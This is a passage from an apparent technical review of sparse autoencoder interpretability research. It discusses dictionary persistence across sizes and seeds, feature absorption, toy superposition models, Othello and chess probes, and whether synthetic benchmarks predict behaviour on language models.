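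Peng and colleagues measured how common such ties are in their largest dictionary for the Gemini model. They counted a pair of latents as parent and child under these main conditions:

- The parent fires on at least 70% of the texts on which the child fires, after allowing for sampling error.
- The child fires on at most half of the parent's texts.
- The parent fires at least five times as often with the child as it does overall.

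They found 114,762 such pairs, after removing those that only skipped a generation. Chen and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires co-occurrence far below 1/√m, which is about 0.28% for m = 131,072 features. If the latents are even roughly like the model's features, more than 100,000 pairs co-occur at a rate at least 250 times this limit.

Peng and colleagues' own theorem for small dictionaries has a weaker condition. For any pair of features, each must occur without the other in at least some fixed share of its appearances. They illustrate this with someone who describes the view from a window and often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. This person could invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words are therefore more efficient if trees and sidewalks are each often seen alone.

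No method can separate two features that always occur together, and the training objective may provide little incentive to separate two that usually do. Suppose one feature is present on one input in 10,000, and a second accompanies it 99% of the time. A billion activations then contain 100,000 examples of the first feature, 1,000 of them without the second. Those 1,000 examples could be enough to work out the first feature's direction, but separating the two features improves the reconstruction on only one input in a million. On the other 99,000 examples, a merged latent represents both features with one active unit instead of two.

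### Rare features and small dictionaries

No one knows how many features a language model has, and there could well be more than any dictionary trained so far can hold. If so, the theorem by Peng and colleagues guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

A rough estimate suggests that this guarantee covers no features for ordinary autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 explained 89.2% of the variance with 64 active latents. If the unexplained 10.8% came from perpendicular features as strong as those latents, the autoencoder would miss about 8 features per input. The theorem would then cover only features whose probability is at least 8 times its constant C. Since no probability exceeds 1, it would cover nothing unless C were below 1/8.

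As the theorem predicts, common latents are more reproducible in practice than rare ones. In the GPT-2 experiments, latents that reappeared in nearly every training run fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in almost none. But even the rarer latents fired an average of about 1.8 million times each over a billion training activations, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain why the typical one rarely reappeared. When training was extended to ten billion activations, about 8% of latents were still irreproducible.

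### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Since nobody can check the conditions directly, Peng and colleagues tested some of the consequences. If the conditions hold, a larger dictionary should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones, and two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that appear often in both sets of texts.

They used gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into a single vector, and trained TopK autoencoders on the vectors of about 90 million texts. The autoencoders had nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the number of active latents rose with dictionary size from 32 to 128. Two latents from different dictionaries could match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, and each latent could match at most one latent in another dictionary. A latent counted as persistent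 if it had a match in every larger dictionary. The table compares how many latents were persistent with how many matched latents in a same-sized dictionary trained from a different random seed, which sets the initial weights.

| Latents | Matched under another seed, Gemini | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
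| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

Chance cannot explain these matches, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. The share of about 70% comes from the most favorable of the three sizes. The dictionaries of 32,768 latents had a lower share, although their latents needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. The number of persistent latents still grew with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as the theory predicts. At the largest of the three sizes, persistence was almost as high as agreement between seeds, so most of the unmatched latents may be due to variation between training runs rather than the change in size.

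When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the correlation of their values instead of by their directions, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron ones persisted. Persistence measured by direction fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron when 128 latents in these dictionaries could fire instead of 32.

They trained autoencoder dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text: all the datasets, those based on Wikipedia, those not based on Wikipedia, and two random halves of the list of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the autoencoders' directions matched across collections. For principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. Only two of the ten pairs of collections were designed to have no datasets in common, so shared texts may partly explain the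 autoencoders' highest match rates. Latents that occurred often in both collections were much more likely to match.

### Parent features that disappear and return

A larger dictionary often replaces a general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This seems to contradict the idea that larger dictionaries keep common features. Peng and colleagues predicted that the general latent would return once the dictionary was large enough to hold both it and all the specific ones.

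They tested this on words, city names and species, whose categories are nested. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best and measured its F1 on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For some letters of the alphabet, recovery of the parent fell and then rose. The table shows this for "a" in the Gemini model. It gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired.

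| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Absorption occurred in the dictionary of 2,048 latents, where "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, whose direction also contained part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general latent for "a" fired again, alongside the specific ones.

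Dictionary size alone does not explain why the parent returned, and it may not be the main cause. The smaller dictionaries also had fewer active latents, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let 128 latents fire at every size. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with the toy experiments on a wrongly chosen L0.

### Disagreement between training runs

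Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random initial weights. They paired the latents one to one, as for the MCC, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

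By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared only 30%.

Requiring the encoder vectors to match makes the test stricter than the one Peng and colleagues used. It could in principle reject a correct latent, since a feature's direction and the probe that reads it can be nearly perpendicular, as Garg and colleagues prove, but Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Dictionary size probably matters more. Agreement fell in both studies as dictionaries grew, and the levels at 32,768 latents, 54.5% and 42%, are not far apart.

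Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and looked for each latent's nearest counterpart in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, again with a cutoff of 0.7. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents harmed reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones that were active about as often in total.

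The unstable latents were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were similar from run to run. This resembles the planted features that shared a plane, but the effect is weaker. Those features lay in 2 of the 32 dimensions, while the unstable GPT-2 latents effectively spread over 59 to 65% of the available dimensions and the stable ones over about 80%. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent has this cause.

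Two training runs can learn the same directions and still differ in which latents fire. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public TopK autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, in which 16 latents fire at a time. Some inactive latents are so close to the cutoff that switching off one latent in layer 3 changed which latents fired in layer 4 in 84% of cases. When Li transferred maps of the connections between latents from one training run to another, much of each map disappeared if the second run kept only its own active latents. The missing part belonged to latents just below the cutoff.

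### Latents that split and recombine

A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as dividing the smaller one's latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Adding novel latents mostly improved reconstruction. Adding the other latents without first removing the similar ones from the smaller dictionary mostly made reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

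Enlarging a GPT-2 dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 novel ones. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. This result is compatible with persistence. If every old latent had survived as a single latent and all the others were new, 768 would have been novel. The actual count was 111 lower, so at least 111 latents in the larger dictionary shared their nearest counterpart with another latent, as splitting would predict.

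Some latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine features, as in the earlier example with colors and shapes. To look for these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, used about four of them per direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5%, so the learned directions have parts in common. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others.

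Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Peng and colleagues would expect the general features to separate out if more latents could fire on each token. The GPT-2 experiments don't show which view is right, because L0, the average number of latents active per token, stayed between 35 and 44 while the total number of latents grew from 768 to 98,304. Even with a higher L0, the directions could remain ambiguous. Texts about Einstein are nearly always about a scientist, so a dictionary can include some of the scientist direction in the Einstein latent or leave it out, with almost no effect on sparsity.

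### What else could cause agreement

The theorems predict that dictionaries will agree if the conditions hold, but dictionaries can also agree when the conditions fail. Absorption lowers the loss in every training run, so several runs may learn the same merged latents. In the earlier example of absorption, the usual cutoff would not reveal the merging, because the merged direction's cosine of 0.71 with the child's true direction is just enough for a match. Matching by correlation would not reveal it either, because the parent latent's firing still had a correlation of 0.80 with the parent's presence.

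One type of autoencoder can be more stable than another but recover the correct directions less well. In the GPT-2 experiments, autoencoders with an L1 penalty were by far the most stable, with 81% stable latents and fewer than 1% unstable ones at an L0 of 62. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK autoencoders. But TopK autoencoders were much better at recovering the directions of Song and colleagues' planted features.

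Agreement could also come from the texts. The largest Gemini dictionary has one latent for a standard food-label sentence about a 2,000-calorie diet and another for a fixed template that lists calories from fat, carbohydrates and protein. Any model that gives similar texts similar vectors will place hundreds of copies of such a sentence close together, and an autoencoder can then assign them a latent even if the model itself uses no corresponding feature.

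The comparison with PCA does not rule out this explanation. If two principal components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within their plane, so they would often fail to match even between similar datasets. A stronger control would be k-means, which represents each cluster of texts by its average. If cluster averages matched across datasets as often as latents do, the latents' agreement would be weak evidence for sparse features. Peng and colleagues used k-means to compare how common clusters and latents are, not to test whether cluster averages match across datasets.

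They also compared the largest dictionaries of the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or more. They suggest that different models may represent the same underlying features. But both models embedded the same texts, so clusters in the texts could also produce these matches.

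Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence that text alone is not enough to produce the agreement. When they used the same procedure to train autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. So the agreement depends on something the language model learned in training. That need not be a set of sparse features, because training also teaches a model to group similar texts. Explanations in words can't show which it is, since latents from the random model could also receive high-scoring explanations. Shi and colleagues describe a related finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues, that the strongest examples of a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those of a neuron.

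### Whether embedding models can stand in for generative ones

An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, mainly so that other programs can compare texts. A layer of a generative model produces a vector for every token, which later layers use to predict what comes next. These per-token vectors also carry information such as the position in a line or paragraph, where the curves and dense latents described in earlier sections were found. Comparing texts requires less of this information, so an embedding model's vectors may fit the theorems' assumptions better.

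Agreement between seeds at 32,768 latents was similar in the Gemini model and Pythia-160M. But nobody has repeated the tests across nine sizes and five collections on a generative model, whose internal activations Peng and colleagues call the natural next step. Those tests would need to cover more than one layer, because in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents falls from the early layers to the late ones. In a generative model, researchers could also change a persistent latent and an unstable one and compare the effects on the model's predictions. They can't do this with a finished embedding because it has no later layers.

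## Trained networks whose answers are partly known

A small network trained on artificial inputs has later layers that use its activations, unlike a generator of planted data. The researcher chooses the features in the inputs, but training sets the matrix A of feature directions. The directions in *SynthSAEBench* started as random vectors, whereas a trained network may leave out some features, merge others, or arrange directions based on which features occur together. Researchers can read the learned directions from the network's weights and check a method's results against them. The correct answer is what the network learned, which can differ from what the researcher put into the inputs.

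### What a small network stores

The best-known example is the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses m feature values into d dimensions and then estimates them from the result:

x = Az

ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b)

Training adjusts A and b to lower the average of

I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1.

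Two equally important features in one dimension show why sparsity matters. The network can represent only feature 1 and always output the average value p/2 for feature 2. Its loss is then the variance of feature 2, which is p/3 − p²/4. It can also give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1. As in the earlier example, the ReLU then limits errors to cases where both features are present, and each estimate is wrong by the smaller of the two values. This gives a loss of p²/3, which is lower than the loss from dropping feature 2 whenever p is below 4/7. Sharing the dimension has four times the loss of dropping a feature when both are always present, but only about a nineteenth of it at p = 0.05.

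Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch between such solutions, both in formulas like these and in trained networks. They also trained networks with 5 dimensions on 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always present, the networks stored only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

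With 400 identical features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. To detect these, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (âᵢ · aⱼ)²

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. For three directions at 120 degrees, this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and for an opposite pair it is 1/2. The measured fractions clustered at these values and a few others, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon.

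Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy network. The geometry depends on the features being identical. As they made one of the five features in a pentagon less frequent, the pentagon became distorted, and eventually the network dropped that feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. The shapes also suit a network that only has to return each feature separately and uses the same matrix for storing and reading. Bal found that even this type of network can lack regular shapes. In a network with 20 dimensions and 160 features, each present 1% of the time, every feature overlapped slightly with many others and had only about 0.08 of a dimension to itself.

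The list of input features can also be the wrong standard for judging what a method recovers from these networks. Like the months in the earlier experiment, features that occur together get perpendicular directions only if there is enough room. Elhage and colleagues found that with very little room, the network stores only their sum. An autoencoder that returns one latent for the sum then describes the network correctly, but it would fail a comparison with the original features. Similarly, the network in Bal's audit received 32 features but stored only 22, so no method could recover more than 69% of the original list.

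Too little training can also mislead researchers. In networks with as many dimensions as features, where all the features could fit at right angles to each other, Bal classified 82% of the rarest features as superposed after 1,500 training steps. The superposition disappeared when training was extended to 8,000 steps.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

A network also computes new values from its features, and a researcher can be wrong about how it does so. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs to test APD, a method that splits a network's weights into components. The inputs are mostly zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). It represents each input by a fixed random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries the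 inputs past the neurons to the output. The neurons therefore seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

The simplest solution uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested computation in superposition, where a network uses shared neurons to compute more functions than it has neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and Braun and colleagues counted this as finding the network's "ground truth mechanisms". But they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation.

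Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the connection returns (I − M)x instead of x, where M is a matrix of small overlaps. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target and varied M. With M = 0, it did no better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. Its advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. When they removed the mixing term from a trained network and continued training, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution.

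A rough calculation shows how an extra task can lower the loss. Suppose one input is active. If it is positive, the ideal output is its value times a column of I + M, and 50 neurons can reproduce only 50 of the 100 directions that these columns span. When M is zero, all directions matter equally and half of the squared output is lost. When M is nonzero, some directions matter more than others, and the network can keep the important ones. This gain is proportional to the size of M's entries, while the errors that M adds on negative inputs grow with the square of that size. For a symmetric random M, the loss is lowest when the entries are about 0.028, where it is about 24% below 0.083.

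In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.032, in size. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because their network outperformed the simple solution there, but by this calculation that choice also nearly maximizes the false advantage. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the 50 directions that M strengthens most, which fits the calculation. APD had returned the 100 components its designers expected, so its apparent success did not reveal their mistake.

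Without the residual connection, the task is just the 100 ReLU functions, but the network then learns the simple solution. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026; Heimersheim also co-authored both earlier papers) changed the loss as well, averaging the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. This gives large errors more weight. Four errors of ½ add as much to the squared loss as one error of 1, but only a quarter as much to the new one. The network trained this way computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple solution's. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had this effect.

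Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each input activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. Two random sets of five neurons out of 50 share half a neuron on average, so inputs interfere little when few are active. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which roughly undoes the encoding. To test this account, they moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons of another. The largest output was then always the second input's.

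Given the sets, a description with only three numbers has 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Well-designed sets that did not come from the network give a similarly low loss, so low loss alone would not show that someone had found the network's own sets. Some of the variation in the individual weights also remains unexplained. Still, this network is a better test case for methods such as APD than the original, because its answer key comes from analyzing the trained weights. The computation differed between the two losses even though the list of 100 functions was the same.

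Storing features in superposition may also be easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions of sparse inputs, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the results.

### Chess and Othello

When a larger network is trained on a board game, part of the answer is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers with eight layers and 512 dimensions, one trained on chess and one on Othello. The networks receive only lists of moves, but they need to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. The researchers can calculate the true board after every move and check whether an autoencoder's latents correspond to facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

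They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent reaches for each fact about a square, averaged over all such facts, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the autoencoder found 48% of the facts. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from latents that each indicate some fact with at least 95% precision. The table shows the best results.

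| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference between trained and untrained networks shows that the autoencoders detect something the network learned. But they mostly did not assign a single latent to each fact, even though the linear probes show that nearly every fact can be read from a single direction. The autoencoders' high reconstruction scores suggest that they spread the information over many latents, each responding to a narrower situation.

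The Othello coverage scores are hard to interpret because a latent that always fires would have an F1 of about 0.4. At an average point in the game, a given player has a disc on a given square about a quarter of the time. In chess, a particular piece is on a particular square only about 3% of the time, so a latent that always fires would score about 0.06.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also point out that the scoring software divides by 192 Othello facts although it scores only 128, which caps coverage at 0.667. If the cap applies to the published scores, the 0.52 should be 0.78, and the 0.27 for the untrained network should be 0.41, which is about what a latent that always fires would get. The probes' 0.99 is above the cap, so at least that score must come from a different calculation.

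Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs on the Othello network, each with about 220 active latents. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the design strongly affects reconstruction even at similar sparsity.

Othello is also a poor model of superposition. Two directions per square can record whether it is empty or whose disc it holds, so the whole board fits into 128 of the 512 dimensions without overlap. The board is not sparse either, since about half the squares hold a disc on average during a game. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello network have far more active features than those for language models. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, basis pursuit would typically stop working at about 92 active features, well below the 220 latents used by Cao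 and colleagues.

Researchers also had to correct the list of facts. The first to study the Othello network looked for black and white discs and needed a nonlinear probe to find them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained on these labels are accurate.

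Even the corrected list leaves out some structure. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the network's directions combine a part for the square with a part for the disc's owner. Cao and colleagues built a probe with this structure that was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for separate probes, and used 58% as many parameters. A dictionary treats every combination of square and owner as a separate feature, so it cannot represent the parts that the combinations share.

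### Names in a sentence and known programs

Researchers can sometimes build an answer key for one narrow task in ordinary language. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Earlier research had found which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, contribute to this answer, and that they rely on three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

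Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. The direction for "the other name is Anna" is the average activation over all sentences in which this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated every activation as

overall average + direction for the repeated name + direction for the other name + direction for the order.

Apart from the constant average, this is the planted model with exactly three active features, each with value 1. The trained model could still do the task when this approximation replaced its real activations, so for these sentences a sparse sum of fixed directions is enough for the model to do the task. Other choices of attributes did not work better, and a more flexible set ended up approximating the same directions.

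They used this dictionary as a standard for autoencoders, which they tested in three ways:

- whether the model can do the task with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and whether it fails without them,
- whether changing a few latents can replace one attribute, such as a name, without affecting the others, and
- whether latents that seem to stand for an attribute also have the matching effect on the output.

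These tests check whether the autoencoder's directions are as useful as the supervised dictionary's, not whether they are the same. Autoencoders trained on general text and those trained on the task's own sentences both had interpretable latents for the task. Some of those trained on the task's sentences, including TopK autoencoders, allowed edits about as precise as the supervised dictionary's. However, autoencoders tended to split one attribute into many latents and to favor features with large values. The method takes considerable work for each task because someone must first find out which attributes the model uses.

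Another approach starts from a known program. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates short programs for tasks such as sorting or counting into transformer weights, so the location of every variable is known. Each variable usually has its own directions, perpendicular to those of the others, so the compiled transformer has no superposition unless someone compresses it afterwards. Its weights also look different from those of a trained network.

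InterpBench, a collection from 2024, instead trains networks to match known programs. Training copies one component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and teaches the network to give the answer the program would give if the matching variable were copied the same way. It also teaches the network to keep its answer unchanged when the copied activation belongs to an unrelated component. The resulting weights look more natural, but the program specifies only which component holds which variable. Training still determines the directions within each component, so these networks are better for testing methods that locate computations than for testing dictionaries.

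### Whether the network uses a recovered direction

A probe can read a fact from an activation even if no later layer uses it. There is stronger evidence that the Othello network uses its directions for discs. When researchers added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given square, the network's predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a test for other copies of this information. Researchers removed the two directions the probe used for a square, then trained a new probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three options, so there was no second copy that a linear probe could read.

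Bal ran tests of this type on the latents of autoencoders trained on the toy network with 22 stored features. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine and made two interventions:

1. **Ablation.** Only one feature is present. Setting its latent to zero should lower the network's output for that feature and leave the other outputs alone. The score, called specificity, is the drop in the right output divided by the average change in the others.
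2. **Steering.** The feature is absent. Switching on its latent, with the correct sign, should raise the output for that feature and no other.

In the first experiment, the median specificity of ablation was 169 for an autoencoder with 4 active latents and zero for one with 13. Across both autoencoders, the correlation between a latent's cosine and the logarithm of its specificity was 0.66. Bal then repeated the experiment with fixed random seeds and considered only latents that fired. The correlation was 0.86 for the better autoencoder and 0.47 for the one with the less reliable dictionary, so cosine was a weaker guide to a latent's effect in the latter autoencoder.

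Part of this correlation is inevitable in the toy network, because its output for feature i is ReLU(aᵢ · x + bᵢ). Moving the activation along a direction close to aᵢ must change that output unless the ReLU blocks the change. In a language model, no such rule connects the direction that stores a feature to how later layers use it. The experiment is more informative about whether a latent fires when its feature is present. In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the worse autoencoder never fired on their features, so ablating them had no effect.

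A latent can be useless for detecting a feature and still work for steering. One feature in the better autoencoder shared a latent with a feature in the opposite direction and never activated it. Ablating the latent had a specificity of zero for this feature, but forcing the latent on with a negative sign raised the feature's output with a specificity of 310. Someone who tested the latent only by steering would not notice that it fails to detect the feature.

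Bal's abstract gives a more alarming figure, that up to 77% of features passing a cosine cutoff of 0.9 had latents that never fired. This percentage is the 17 out of 22, but the 22 were all the matched features, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the cutoff. In the repeated experiment, the latents never fired for 3 of the 18 features that passed the cutoff in the worse autoencoder and 2 of the 22 in the better one. In the original runs, an average of about 2 features passed the cutoff in the worse autoencoder. Bal attributes the changed counts to training ending at different weights, but the increase from about 2 to 18 is far larger than the variation among the original three runs.

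Bal also applied the method to a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts, each with eight sentences that contained it and eight that did not. Each concept's estimated direction was the difference between the averages for the two sets of sentences. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean the dictionary has too few separate latents, but averages over eight sentences are also imprecise, and Bal does not settle on a cause.

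One independent researcher did the audit and published the code. The repeated experiment used one random seed for each autoencoder. The ablations tested each feature on its own, so it is still unknown whether a latent that works for an isolated feature also works when several features compete for the same few active latents.

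## Whether toy results predict results on language models

Researchers mostly run planted-feature experiments to learn about language models. They may conclude that a method that fails on planted data will also fail on a language model. They may also conclude that a method that outperforms others on planted data will outperform them on a language model, which is a stronger claim and needs more evidence.

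### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test, meaning that passing it is a minimum requirement. If a design fails when activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions, they argue, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where activations may fit that description only roughly.

They also use the argument to explain why autoencoders fall short on language models. A common explanation is that the model's features are not fixed directions. Since every design they tested also fell short on the benchmark, they conclude that the bottleneck is the designs and their training. The benchmark does show that these designs have a weakness unrelated to curved or changing features. But both problems could be present on a language model, and the benchmark does not show which is larger.

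The argument works only if the planted data are no harder than a language model's activations. The form x = Az makes the planted data easier in one respect, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to choose how many features to plant, how often each occurs, and how they correlate and nest. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. If a method fails because of one of these choices, it might still work on a language model that differs on that point.

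Some planted data are probably too hard. In the earlier example with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, too many features are active at once for basis pursuit to recover them from a typical input, even with the true directions. *SynthSAEBench* does not have this problem, but it may be harder than a language model in other ways. A child feature's value rises and falls with its parent's, which makes absorption easy. The generator also sets feature directions without accounting for which features occur together, whereas training can arrange a network's directions to limit harmful interference.

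Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to match the amount of overlap. They estimate that the benchmark's directions overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But the typical size of interference also depends on the number of active features. It is proportional to √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions. By this formula, the benchmark's 34 active features in 768 dimensions interfere as much as 102 would in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. The benchmark is harder in this respect if the model has fewer than 102 active features per token, and easier if it has more.

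Difficulty also depends on the method. The plain L1 autoencoder did poorly on every measure on a version of the benchmark with deeper trees of features, but it had the best MCC of the five designs on a version with widely varying feature values. Someone who used only the deeper-tree version could have rejected this design, and a language model might resemble either version.

Few results on the benchmark are outright failures. The best Matryoshka autoencoder had an F1 of 0.88 out of a possible 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want researchers to look for designs that score higher, then check the promising ones on language models. This approach depends on the stronger claim that improvements on planted data carry over to language models.

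### Five patterns found in both settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the stronger claim with five patterns that appear both on their benchmark and in autoencoders for language models.

| Pattern | Designs involved | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka has the best latents but poor reconstruction | One, compared with four others | Another team ranked it last on the same benchmark |
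| Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction but poor latents | One, compared with four others | It chooses each latent to reduce the error |
| Latents detect features less well than linear probes do | All five | Probes learn from labels |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | All five | Almost any detector behaves this way |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally | Two | The researchers tuned JumpReLU for the planted data |

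Researchers had already reported all five patterns on language models, so none of them was a prediction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included nesting and correlations in the generator because earlier work had linked both to failures of autoencoders. If the generator had not reproduced the known patterns, they could have revised it.

The two patterns that appear in all five designs are also the least surprising. When more latents can fire on each input, each latent detects its feature more often but also fires more often when the feature is absent. This would happen on almost any data. Similarly, a probe trained on labels should usually beat a method without labels, whether or not the data resemble a language model's activations.

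JumpReLU and BatchTopK both apply a threshold to a linear reading, so it is not surprising that they can perform similarly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got similar results by changing JumpReLU's starting threshold and other settings to suit the planted data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran both designs on the benchmark with their own settings, JumpReLU was clearly better at recovering directions at an L0 of 20, and the two were nearly equal only at an L0 of 100.

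The patterns for Matryoshka and matching pursuit are more informative, because they concern which design is better. But each depends on a single design, and the runs by Korznikov and colleagues contradict the Matryoshka result. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that tests on board-game models, where part of the answer is known, did not show an advantage for Matryoshka.

If matching pursuit reconstructs well by exploiting interference, its advantage over other designs should be larger in language models with fewer dimensions, as it was on planted data. Researchers could test this new prediction on models of different widths, although such models also differ in other ways.

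The evidence from language models on Matryoshka and matching pursuit comes from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Agreement between toy results and SAEBench results is evidence of transfer only if SAEBench's metrics measure the quality of latents.

### Testing the metrics on planted features

Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics, all of which are proxy metrics:

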